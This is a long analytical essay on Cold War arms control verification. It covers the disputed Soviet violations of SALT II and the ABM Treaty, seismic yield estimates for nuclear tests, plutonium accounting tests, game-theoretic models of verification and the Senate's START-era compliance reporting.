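Reagan's most important response to the alleged pattern was to stop observing SALT II. In June 1985 he had offered the Soviets more time, saying that future American decisions would depend on whether they showed comparable restraint, corrected their violations, reversed their military build-up and negotiated seriously. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. He later wrote that the "continuing pattern of noncompliant Soviet behavior" was the primary reason for this decision.

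American forces stayed within the limits for another six months, until the United States deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles on 28 November. Washington also said that, unless the threat changed significantly, it would not deploy more long-range missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union had.

Reagan could have justified this decision without claiming a pattern. He had found that the Soviets had tested and deployed a missile that SALT II banned and had exceeded its limit on missiles and bombers. Those charges concerned the treaty's main provisions. The treaty would also have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had ratified it. The charges about vented debris and a badly announced military exercise added little to that case.

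There was also political pressure for the decision. In late 1984 TIME reported that some hard-liners seemed to hope a tough compliance report would prepare the way for abandoning SALT. *Conservatives Threatening to Stall Vote on Defense Bill*, a press clipping in the CIA's files, reports that conservative senators led by Wallop threatened to stall the defence budget until Reagan made up his mind. *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian), the secret directive behind the March 1987 report, told officials to use their briefings to "develop support for appropriate responses". None of this makes the findings false. But the United States left SALT II, which it could do with few legal consequences, and stayed in the ABM Treaty, which the Soviets had violated most plainly. It seems to have been choosing which limits were still worth having more than responding to the pattern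 of violations.

The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* suggested a milder course, in which Reagan could keep observing the treaty if he reserved the right to respond proportionately to Soviet violations, for instance by deploying more missiles or bombers.

### Deception, loopholes or hedging

The harshest explanation of Soviet conduct came from the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of private citizens who advised the president. In December 1983 it sent Reagan a study of 25 years of Soviet behaviour that found 17 "material breaches" and ten suspected ones. In 1988 Reagan declined to declare a material breach over the Krasnoyarsk radar. According to TIME, the committee relied heavily on data from David Sullivan, a former CIA analyst who was advising McClure and two other conservative senators.

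Reagan held the study for ten months before sending it to Congress. In the accompanying letter, published by the Reagan Library (1984), he pointed out that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the study's methods or conclusions. A White House official told TIME that "we couldn't embrace the thing even if we believed it," because nobody could explain why the United States was still negotiating with a government that had committed all the violations the study alleged.

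The committee thought that the Soviets signed treaties they were already "planning to violate", according to an account of its briefing in the newsletter *Military Space*, which Eder (1984) reposted online in *Soviet arms control violations*. The briefing described Soviet biological weapons plants expanding just after Moscow signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, and false Soviet data about the SS-16 during the SALT II talks. It also described Soviet crews moving SS-16 equipment under roofs when American intelligence was watching, though they left tracks in the snow. If these reports were accurate, they are much better evidence of deception than the bombers or the debris. The strategist Colin Gray was similarly blunt in the title of an article, "Moscow is Cheating".

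Some of the committee's other evidence was weak. In the Reagan Library's *GAC (General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament) Report*, the committee called a marked increase in noncompliance since 1972 "particularly disturbing." But most of the agreements at issue date from 1972 or later, so one would expect more violations after that year even if Soviet habits had stayed the same. The committee was more careful about Soviet use of chemical weapons in Afghanistan. It found that this did not break the explicit terms of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, because Moscow had reserved the right to use such weapons against countries outside the protocol, such as Afghanistan. It still held that supplying toxins violated the biological weapons convention.

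According to a column by the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, the committee also suggested that the Soviets might be testing American resolve, or causing confusion to hide something worse. This might explain why, in the words of the briefing, they had broken SALT II in ways that "should at least have caused US suspicion". The suggestion also makes the theory very hard to refute, because its supporters can interpret a hidden violation as deception and an obvious one as a test of American resolve.

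Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, gave TIME a simpler explanation. He said the Soviets "usually exploit ambiguities in treaties", and critics of arms control then call this a violation. The SS-25 is an example. SALT II allowed each side one new type of long-range missile, and defined a new type partly as one that differed from existing missiles by more than 5 percent in size or weight. The Soviets declared another missile their new type and called the SS-25 a modernised version of one from the 1960s.

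McClure pointed out that the SS-25 was more than two metres longer or shorter than any similar Soviet missile, and that the weight it could carry differed by more than 200 percent. Senator Joseph Biden replied that the treaty did not count such differences as violations until after the twelfth test, and the Soviets had held three. Wallop, who described the exchange, granted Biden the technical point but thought McClure had the stronger argument, because more tests would not change the missile's size.

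Krepon's account applies well to the SS-25 and to disputes over undefined words such as "rapid" reloading. It applies less well to Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviets used vague wording as an excuse but the radar's location was plainly a violation. It hardly applies to biological weapons, because the convention banned producing and stockpiling them for hostile use and set no numerical limit to stretch.

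Thomas Longstreth of the Arms Control Association thought the Soviets were hedging. They were "showing us what they can do if arms control breaks down completely", he told TIME. The magazine applied the same idea to missile defence, describing the Soviets as "poised on the starting line" in case the United States committed to a race in space. Hedging fits the scattered missile-defence research better than a plan for an immediate national defence does. But not all of the Soviet activity can have been a response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, because the Soviets began building the Krasnoyarsk radar years before Reagan announced that programme.

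Kenneth Adelman, who headed the US arms control agency, thought Soviet violations had the same effect whatever their motive. He told TIME that if only one side kept its commitments, that side was disarming unilaterally. But *Great strategic debate*, an earlier article from his agency, had found that cheating brought no significant advantages in the disputes over SALT I, nuclear tests and biological weapons.

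Wallop thought both camps were arguing about trivia. He cared less about whether the Soviets could reload a missile silo "rapidly" in the legal sense than about the fact that they practised firing a second round, which meant they were planning to fight on after a nuclear exchange. Reagan's national security adviser sent the president Wallop's article in October 1983. Wallop was right that a legal activity can be more dangerous than an illegal one. But he was no longer judging Soviet compliance, since a country could do everything he feared without breaking its agreements.

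### From five findings to one conclusion

A worked example with invented numbers shows what it takes for weak findings to support a strong conclusion. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent probability that the Soviet Union is acting in bad faith, which is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Five findings then arrive, each twice as likely if the Soviets are acting in bad faith as if they are not. If the findings are independent, each one doubles the odds:

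1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of about 89 percent. Any one of the findings alone would have raised the probability only to 33 percent, so an analyst who dismissed each as too weak would have missed a strong case.

Now suppose all five findings have one cause, such as a decision to build a particular missile. If that decision is twice as likely under bad faith, and the five findings follow from it automatically, the analyst can double the odds only once. The probability of bad faith is then 33 percent, no matter how many such findings are on the list.

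Doubtful findings are weaker evidence still. Suppose a government in bad faith would commit a certain violation 60 percent of the time and an honest one 30 percent of the time. Knowing for certain that the violation happened doubles the odds of bad faith. But if the available evidence is only three times as likely when the violation happened as when it did not, it multiplies those odds by about 1.4. Five independent findings of this quality raise the probability of bad faith from 20 percent to about 55 percent. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the violation happened, as "ambiguous" might suggest, does not change the odds.

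The number of findings is also unclear. The administration began with seven issues and soon had nineteen, while the advisory committee counted 17 breaches and ten suspected ones. In September 1985 senators sent Reagan a list of 32 violations from his reports and 22 more from the press, and told him that nobody had aggregated them before (*Letter to the President from Senate on Soviet Arms Control Violations*, 1985, preserved by the CIA). These lists overlap heavily. An analyst who treated the senators' 32 as independent, and doubled the odds of bad faith for each, would end up with odds of more than a billion to one.

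### Which Soviet findings were independent

Several of the SALT findings came from the SS-25. The Soviets built it, encrypted data from its tests and based it at old missile sites, and the United States recorded a violation for each. In 1984 officials also said that if the SS-25 was not a new type, as Moscow claimed, it broke a separate rule on warhead weight. That was a fair answer to the Soviet defence, but it was an alternative to the main charge, so it could not count as additional evidence. Someone judging intent should treat most of these findings as the result of one decision.

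The missile-defence findings overlap in a similar way. Krasnoyarsk and the three legal radars could all be part of one early-warning network. The kind of equipment at Gomel had already raised concern about movable components. Both air-defence findings concern whether anti-aircraft weapons could stop missiles. That leaves perhaps three or four separate pieces of evidence out of six, and an ordinary research programme could account for some of them.

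Other findings were more clearly unrelated to each other. The military exercise took place in September 1981, when Moscow was putting pressure on Poland, and that is enough to explain the poor notice it gave. Vented debris had nothing to do with missiles. The charge that Soviet tests were too large was separate from both, although every estimate behind it depended on the same disputed measurement method.

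The biological weapons finding was the most independent and by far the most telling. It involved different facilities and a different treaty, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for keeping a programme one has promised to end. If such a finding is ten times as likely under bad faith as under good faith, it alone raises the probability of bad faith from 20 percent to 71 percent, more than three independent findings of the weaker kind could together. The case for Soviet bad faith therefore depended far more on whether the United States was right about these weapons than on how many violations it listed.

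The same committee graded even the separate groups, so any bias in its judgement affected every grade. It mostly studied conduct that somebody already suspected, and kept no comparable count of the provisions that the Soviets observed. Soviet secrecy could also be a common cause of the encrypted tests, the refusal to discuss debris and the meagre notice of exercises, even if there was no plan to break treaties.

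The calculation also assumes that a government that cheats on one agreement would cheat on all of them, but Soviet conduct varied between agreements. In December 1987 Reagan reported that the Soviets were so far following new European rules on announcing military exercises. A year later, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), his administration said that they had resolved, or were resolving, the INF Treaty violations it had raised, "unlike other instances of Soviet noncompliance". The New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* attributed the improvement to the thaw between the superpowers. The Soviets may also have complied better because both agreements let foreign inspectors onto their territory.

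## How uncertain measurements add up: nuclear tests and missing plutonium

The charge that Soviet nuclear tests exceeded the legal limit depended almost entirely on measurement. American analysts estimated the size of more than 200 explosions, and some estimates were over the limit by amounts that could easily have been error. No single test proved much, so the dispute was about what the tests showed together. Inspectors at nuclear plants have a similar problem when their figures show a little plutonium missing month after month.

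### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Russian account *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), negotiators wrote the treaty in about three weeks and left a blank space for the limit, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev settled at their Moscow summit. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon arrived proposing 100. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 because the Defense Secretary would accept nothing lower, according to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993). This limit suited the American weapons programme, and an explosion slightly above it was hardly more dangerous than one slightly below.

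Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments also agreed on a tolerance. They would not treat "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year as a violation, although either side could ask to discuss them. This became known as the "whoops" clause. It covered the number, size and intent of breaches, but it did not define "slight" or set out how to tell an accidental breach from a deliberate one.

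The clause also covered only unexpected yields, not errors in foreign measurements of them. American officials later blurred this distinction. In the January 1984 fact sheet, published by the Reagan Library, they attributed the tolerance to the difficulty of "predicting" yields, but in March 1987 Reagan attributed it to the difficulty of "estimating" them.

The limit took effect on 31 March 1976. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they would observe it. In the 1984 fact sheet, officials called the evidence on Soviet testing "ambiguous" and said they could not reach a definitive conclusion, but they still found that "a number of tests" were a likely violation. They did not publicly say which tests or how many, so the accusation concerned the tests as a group.

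### How seismologists estimate a yield

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Seismologists record the fastest of the resulting waves, called P waves, at stations thousands of kilometres away. They calculate a magnitude from the height of the waves, average it over many stations, and convert it into a yield with a formula of this form:

magnitude = a + b × log(yield)

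The constants *a* and *b* come from explosions of known yield. The American formula was based on US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The US government kept its constants secret, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's technical advisers. But Evernden and Marsh (1987) pointed out that enough American yields were public for outsiders to work out the relationship for Nevada. The congressional study gives a full formula for another type of wave, and its slope near 150 kilotons is about 0.76, so 0.75 is a reasonable value of *b* for an example.

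Estimates made this way vary because the rock and the paths of the waves differ from place to place. American officials usually described the uncertainty as a "factor of two", which means that if a bomb yields exactly 150 kilotons, 95 percent of the estimates will fall between 75 and 300, and half will fall above 150. A country that tests right at the limit will therefore seem to break it half the time, even if the analysts make no systematic mistake. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviets set off twenty such bombs, there was a 92 percent chance that at least one would be estimated at 225 kilotons or more.

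The Office compared this to enforcing a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit. Officers do not fine a driver whom radar clocks at 58.7, because radar and speedometers are not that accurate. The Office suggested that, by the same standard, analysts would need an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons before concluding that a violation was likely.

Random error in yield estimates does not help a country that plans to cheat repeatedly. The Defense Department told senators in 1987 that the uncertainty gave a cheat a great deal of room. Its witness said that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", really have been as large as 300. But the chance that a 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 or less was under 1 in 40. The chance of this happening with two such tests was about 1 in 1,600, and with three about 1 in 64,000. These figures slightly understate a cheat's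 chances, because analysts would object only at estimates of about 190 kilotons or more. A 300-kiloton test would be estimated below that level about one time in ten, but three in a row would all be estimated below it only one time in a thousand.

### An error common to every test

A more serious flaw was that the Nevada formula overestimated the yield of bombs tested at the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan. The rock there is old and cold and transmits P waves well, while the rock beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of their energy. The same bomb therefore produces a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

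Suppose the difference is 0.15 in magnitude and the analyst makes no correction for it. A Soviet test of 150 kilotons will then appear to be:

150 × 10^(0.15 ÷ 0.75) = 150 × 10^0.2 ≈ 238 kilotons

The real difference was probably larger. Some seismic waves travel along the surface and mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada, so seismologists could compare them with P waves from the same explosions. The comparison suggested a difference of 0.3 to 0.4. Without a correction, a difference of 0.35 would make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 440 kilotons.

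This is a shared error, meaning that it affects every measurement in a set, and adding more measurements does not reduce it. Random errors partly cancel when analysts average many tests. If the yield estimate for one test is uncertain by a factor of two, the average of twenty is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.17. If all twenty tests were at 150 kilotons, an unbiased method would almost always put the average between 128 and 175. But an uncorrected error of 0.15 in magnitude would put it between about 204 and 278. The analysts would be nearly certain that the Soviets were cheating, and every further legal test would make them more certain.

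Something like this happened after the limit took effect in 1976. The Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began to report yields well over 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for geology. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure not to underestimate a Soviet test.

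That caution makes some sense for a single test, because it lowers the risk of missing a violation, but it has a much worse effect over a series of tests. If the right correction was 0.35 and analysts applied half of it, they would still estimate a 150-kiloton test at about 257 kilotons. A country that often tested near the limit would then appear to exceed it regularly.

Critics of the treaty thought the correction was the mistake. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adjusted its calculations to avoid confronting Moscow, so that tests of around 300 kilotons counted as legal. It was reasonable to be suspicious of a correction that removed an awkward problem, especially since no American had measured a bomb of known yield at the Soviet site. But there had been evidence for a correction since before the treaty. In 1965 the United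 States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island with similarly cold rock, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

The accusers' better argument was that the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan grew markedly after the treaty's first two years. This compares Soviet tests at one site with each other, so the error from geology cancels out. The growth was real, but it did not show how large the tests had become. If the Soviets had begun by testing right at the limit, they must have exceeded it later, but nobody knew whether they had begun there. They might also have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from their Arctic site.

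The best estimates were close to what one would expect from a country testing up to the limit. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used a correction of 0.35 to calculate yields for the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986, and the Office of Technology Assessment reproduced their results. The average yield was about 153 kilotons and the highest 176 using P waves alone. Including surface waves where available lowered the average to 150 and the highest to 161.

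With a smaller correction, about ten of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests when analysts used the same method. Even if all ten Soviet tests had really exceeded the limit, that would have been no more than about one a year, which the "whoops" clause would have excused if the excesses were slight and unintended. The estimates therefore gave little reason to think that the Soviets had violated the limit, though they don't prove that the Soviets never exceeded it.

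### The split of 1987 and the withdrawal of the charge

Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalled that by 1987 the American interagency committee was split three to three. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the Secretary of Defense believed that the Soviets had probably violated the treaty, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. They disagreed about the size of the correction for geology. Counting agencies was a poor way to settle this because the three votes for a violation all depended on the same number.

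President Reagan broke the tie in favour of a likely violation. His March 1987 report acknowledged that the government was still reviewing how it estimated yields, but kept the finding in the meantime. It did not mention that half the agencies disagreed.

In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency told Congress that the "totality of evidence" had strengthened the finding. When asked to explain, the director said that the United States called a violation likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. This reasoning was mistaken, because a poor measurement makes violation and compliance equally hard to establish.

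The treaty already provided data that seismologists could use to correct the formula. Once both countries ratified it, each would tell the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct testing area. But the Senate would not ratify the treaty, partly because senators doubted the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. Van der Vink and Paine thought the delay suited officials who wanted to keep testing and who feared that settling the dispute would lead to a complete test ban. They quoted a former Pentagon official who had said much the same in 1988, soon after leaving the administration.

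Hafemeister also thought that politics had shaped the 1987 finding. But all three writers had taken part in the dispute. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged to put seismic stations near the Soviet test site. So their account of official motives needs more caution than the geological evidence, which many other scientists had examined.

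In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and engineers estimate the yield from how fast it shortens. Reagan officials gave the method's uncertainty as a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment expected seismologists to do as well from a distance once they had a few explosions of known yield at the Soviet site.

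In the Nevada experiment, CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while Soviet seismologists, measuring from far away, estimated 140. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty, which was justified because the excess was well within the method's uncertainty. Soviet tests with similar readings should have received the same allowance.

The measurement in Kazakhstan mattered more because it gave the Americans an independent yield to compare with their seismic readings. A correction based on it would apply to old tests as well as new ones. The Office of Technology Assessment had noted before the experiment that a government with years of illegal tests to hide would have been unlikely to offer such a measurement, so the offer itself was some evidence of good faith.

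In February 1990 the administration of George H. W. Bush grudgingly stopped calling the Soviet tests a likely violation, still writing in its new report that "past evidence suggested" some tests above the limit. Hafemeister attributed the change to the 1988 measurements and a proper correction for geology. The treaty entered into force in December 1990. The episode still damages American credibility. When US intelligence accused Russia in 2019 of very small secret tests, a post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2019) cited US intelligence's record of faulty judgement on Soviet testing.

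### Testing for slow theft of plutonium

Ten tests of 160 kilotons could matter together mainly as evidence of intent, or because weapon designers learned something from the extra yield, but they are not equivalent to one test of 1,600 kilotons. Stolen plutonium accumulates, so somebody who takes a little every month will eventually have enough for a bomb.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, therefore applies its threshold to a total. Its "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount with which a country might be able to make one bomb. To find out whether any is missing, inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for":

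material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

The result is almost never zero, even when no one has diverted any material, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors distinguish abrupt diversion, which means removing a significant quantity at once or within a short time, from protracted diversion, which means taking it in small portions. Suppose a thief takes 0.7 kilograms a month from a smaller plant, and the monthly figure has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. Without any theft, the plant would still show a shortage of at least 0.7 kilograms about one month in four, so a single month's shortage of that size wouldn't reveal the theft.

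Over a year the thief takes 8.4 kilograms. The monthly measurement errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of months, to about 3.5 kilograms. The total shortage is about 2.4 standard deviations, and a plant with no theft would show a shortage that large less than once in a hundred years.

The best test depends on how the thief works. The table compares an alarm based on each month's figure with one based on the year's total. Each alarm has a 5 percent chance of going off during a year in which nothing is stolen.

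| How the thief takes 8.4 kg | Chance of an alarm from monthly figures | Chance of an alarm from the yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| All in one month | Over 99% | 78% |
| 0.7 kg a month for a year | 28% | 78% |

Waiting for the yearly total also lets a theft go unnoticed for most of a year. Cumulative-sum tests, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced for factory quality control in 1954, avoid much of this delay. Each month, inspectors add the new shortage to a running total, subtract a small allowance, and reset the total to zero if it is negative. The reset prevents years of good figures from hiding a theft that has just begun.

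With an allowance of 0.35 kilograms and an alarm at 3 kilograms, this test would detect the theft after about eight months on average, before the loss reached a significant quantity. An honest plant would have a false alarm about once every five years. Lowering the alarm level would detect the theft sooner but cause more false alarms at honest plants.

Real monthly errors are not fully independent. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so an error in weighing it creates a false shortage in one month and a false surplus in the other. These cancel in the running total, which makes cumulative tests more useful.

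Errors that all the measurements share do not cancel when the measurements are added. Suppose the plant's scale is also off by the same unknown amount every month, with a standard deviation of half a kilogram. Over a year this adds an uncertainty of 6 kilograms, so the thief's 8.4 kilograms amount to 1.2 standard deviations instead of 2.4. Adding more months hardly helps, because the scale's total error grows as fast as the total stolen. However many years the inspectors add together, the shortage will never exceed 1.4 standard deviations.

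Real plants also lose plutonium without any theft. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the discrepancy had grown to about 70 kilograms by 1994, almost nine significant quantities. Most of it was plutonium dust stuck inside the equipment, and the operator took the equipment apart and cleaned it to recover the dust. A cumulative test was bound to raise an alarm about such a loss, and the alarm would have been correct in that the plutonium was not where the accounts recorded it.

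For this reason, inspectors treat an alarm as grounds for further checks, not as proof of theft. They can recalibrate the scale, as the experiment in Kazakhstan allowed seismologists to check their formula. They can also look at seals and camera recordings, which a faulty scale does not affect. But the method requires something inspectors can weigh, which is one difficulty in applying it to leaks of AI knowledge.

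### Why a better system can leave more doubt

The political scientist Barry O'Neill argued in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991) that verification should deter violations and avoid false accusations, and that a system that does both better can leave the government using it less sure what to believe. He therefore thought Reagan's officials were wrong to seek verification that would leave little room for ambiguity.

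He objected to judging a system only by its chance of catching a cheat, since a government that always accuses its rival will never miss a violation. One also has to know how often the system leads to false accusations. In the test-ban dispute, the half-sized correction of 1977 made analysts more likely both to catch an illegal test and to condemn a legal one. An explosion of known yield at the Soviet site let them reduce both kinds of error.

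O'Neill's model has two countries. One decides whether to cheat, depending on how much it would gain. The other sees a signal of "guilty" or "innocent" and decides whether to accuse, without knowing exactly how much its rival would gain from cheating. Both know how reliable the signal is, and each chooses its best response to the other. O'Neill invented numbers for a poor monitoring system and a better one, then calculated how both countries would behave.

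| | Poor system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "guilty" signal if the rival cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of a "guilty" signal if the rival complies | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the rival cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of cheating after a "guilty" signal | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of cheating after an "innocent" signal | 50% | 3% |

With the better system, a "guilty" signal is much stronger evidence. It is 7.6 times as likely if the rival cheats as if it complies, compared with 1.5 times for the poor system. But the rival knows this and cheats far less often, so more of the "guilty" signals are false alarms. After such a signal, the odds that the rival cheated are even, and the watching country has no clear reason to accuse or keep quiet. It is still better off, because its rival usually complies and an "innocent" signal is now reassuring.

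The improvement deters the rival only if the rival knows about it. If the watching country improved its system in secret, the rival would go on cheating 53 percent of the time, and a "guilty" signal would mean a 90 percent probability of cheating. The signal would be clearer evidence only because the rival had not been deterred. Similarly, the IAEA has a reason to tell plant operators that it adds up monthly shortages, since a thief who expects this has less to gain from stealing in small portions.

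Better verification does not always reduce cheating, however. In another of O'Neill's examples, a new system cuts false alarms from 20 to 10 percent but raises the chance of catching a cheat only from 44 to 46 percent. The watching country responds by accusing more cautiously. Its rival expects that and cheats slightly more often, 14.3 percent of the time instead of 12.5. Both countries still prefer the new system, because false accusations had been hurting them more than the extra cheating does.

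## The Soviet admission and the rule for marginal violations, from 1989

Nobody ever admitted to an oversized nuclear test, but the Soviet Union eventually admitted that its Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation. In September 1989, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze met US Secretary of State James Baker at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), he told Baker that the radar was for early warning, that Moscow had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, and that it would tear the radar down. Mikhail Gorbachev also promised to tear it down in a letter to President George H. W. Bush that month, and Shevardnadze admitted the violation publicly in October.

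### What Moscow had known

Soviet officials had privately conceded the point years earlier. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty. He explained that its antenna faced into Soviet territory to cover the north-eastern direction from which missiles might come. He added that Soviet officials had repeatedly told the Americans that the station was for monitoring space, and that the Americans disputed this. The Soviet delegation in Geneva was still giving that explanation in September 1988.

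Katayev's note shows what officials knew while the radar was being built. The best source on what they knew when they chose the site is a 1995 book by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet experts who had played key roles in arms control talks. Michael Krepon drew on their account in his Arms Control Wonk post. A lawful site, such as one near Norilsk in the Arctic, would have meant building in brutal weather without supporting infrastructure. After much internal debate, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk, and "the economic rationale proved the determining factor". The planners could also say that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a cover story that Krepon calls "not entirely false".

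CIA Director William Webster had therefore guessed about right in July 1988, when he said that the Soviets needed a radar on the northern periphery but had found only wasteland there. The Soviet diplomat who said that year that those responsible were dead may have meant Ustinov, who died in 1984.

The breach was deliberate and the official explanation was false, as the Reagan administration had maintained. But the twenty senators who had taken the radar for a battle-management radar for a national missile defence were wrong. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the Soviets clearly built it as part of their early-warning network, and that it could not have done much to defend Soviet territory even if it had been able to direct interceptors. The United States therefore had no Soviet military gain to offset.

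Savel'yev and Detinov had served the system they described, and saving money is a more flattering motive than preparing to fight a nuclear war. But their account fits what outsiders could check, including the radar's low frequency and the direction it faced. It weakens the theory that the Soviets were hedging, though some officials may have had other motives even if the cost argument won the debate.

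Moscow kept the treaty's main bargain, the ban on national defences, while knowingly breaking one of the rules that protected it. A rival should have concluded that the Soviets were acting in bad faith about a provision more than about the treaty as a whole. Savel'yev and Detinov wrote that nobody at the time could have imagined "such serious political complications". In other words, the men who chose the site thought they could break the rule without serious consequences. The legalistic school of American verifiers had worried that a government that expected its rival to overlook small breaches would commit one when the lawful alternative was expensive.

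The gravest Soviet violation turned out to involve biological weapons. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the U.S. Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2010 report on the New START treaty, describes a "massive" Soviet organisation called Biopreparat, which researched and produced these weapons under the cover of civilian work. American officials had therefore been right about the charge that counted most towards a finding of bad faith. But the Soviets had mostly kept to the limits on nuclear weapons while hiding this huge forbidden programme, so even proven bad faith under one treaty was an unreliable guide to their conduct under another.

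### Baker's addition

In 1992 the Senate considered START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. Bush (1992) said in *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that it would reduce the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the former Soviet Union by about 40 percent. At the hearings Baker repeated Paul Nitze's definition of effective verification, which concerned only militarily significant violations. According to the Senate committee's report on the treaty, which Hafemeister quotes, Baker added that the United States should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations", even when these posed no immediate danger to the country.

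The Reagan administration had talked about lesser violations too, but Nitze left them out when he defined the standard for senators in 1988. Baker brought them back in a narrower form, asking monitors to notice when there were many small breaches but not to catch every one.

Suppose monitors have a one-in-five chance of detecting each small violation, independently of the others, and analysts want to see three before they call it a pattern. If the other side commits five violations, the analysts will see at least three only about 6 percent of the time. If it commits twenty, they will see at least three about 79 percent of the time. A monitoring system that misses most individual violations can therefore still be likely to reveal a policy of committing them.

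The calculation is weak because it assumes that each violation is detected independently. If a government hides all twenty violations by the same method, such as moving missiles only when no satellite is overhead, the monitors will detect either all of them or none. The chance of detecting a pattern then falls back to one in five.

Such a trick might have worked in the parts of START, Baker's own treaty, where small excesses would have been easiest to hide. According to the 2010 Senate report, Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, testified in 1992 that his agencies would have difficulty counting warheads and spare mobile missiles. The Senate's intelligence committee also had little confidence that the United States could tell how many cruise missiles a bomber was carrying.

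Baker also said less than Nitze about what should follow detection. Nitze's definition requires the United States to detect a violation in time to take away its benefit. Baker mentioned only detecting the pattern, so an administration could meet his requirement by keeping a good record of violations without responding to them. He did not say how many marginal violations make a pattern, whether doubtful cases count, or what the United States should do about a pattern that puts nobody at immediate risk.

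### Setting compliance against violations

The Reagan administration had kept a list of Soviet violations but no matching record of Soviet compliance. The Senate tried to fix this when it approved START on 1 October 1992. Condition Seven of its resolution gave the president 180 days to report on five agreements: SALT I, SALT II, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START. The report was to list violations, probable violations and acts of compliance, and compare the military significance of the violations with that of the compliance. The committee wanted numbers, including how many silos, missiles and launchers the Soviets had destroyed and how many inspections had gone smoothly.

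Hafemeister, who worked for the committee's majority at the time, had a stake in the answer. Jesse Helms, the committee's senior Republican, believed the Soviets would cheat massively, and a full comparison would have helped to show whether they had.

The executive branch replied in March 1993, two months after Bill Clinton became president. Its reply had eleven pages on violations, a little over two on compliance and just over one on the comparison. Officials noted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was to become a furniture factory. On the INF Treaty, they wrote four pages about violations and about a fifth of a page about compliance. On the balance, they wrote only that the treaty's achievements "have strengthened western security". They also removed the words "Military Significance of Treaty Violations" from the title the Senate had asked for.

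Hafemeister called the reply poor scholarship, and he seems right about the INF Treaty, because the Senate committee had already published most of the missing figures. The Soviet Union had destroyed 825 launchers, and 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads. The United States had given up missiles with 856 warheads, a little over a quarter as many. By comparison, there were six minor violations and one probable one, the 72 undeclared SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe.

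Those 72 missiles equal about 4 percent of the missiles the Soviets destroyed, but nearly a quarter of all the SS-23s then known to exist. Hafemeister wanted the government to avoid choosing between such comparisons by estimating what the missiles could do. The Senate committee had made this kind of estimate for START with an exchange model, which simulates a nuclear attack and counts the weapons that survive. The committee ran the model first without the violations and then with them.

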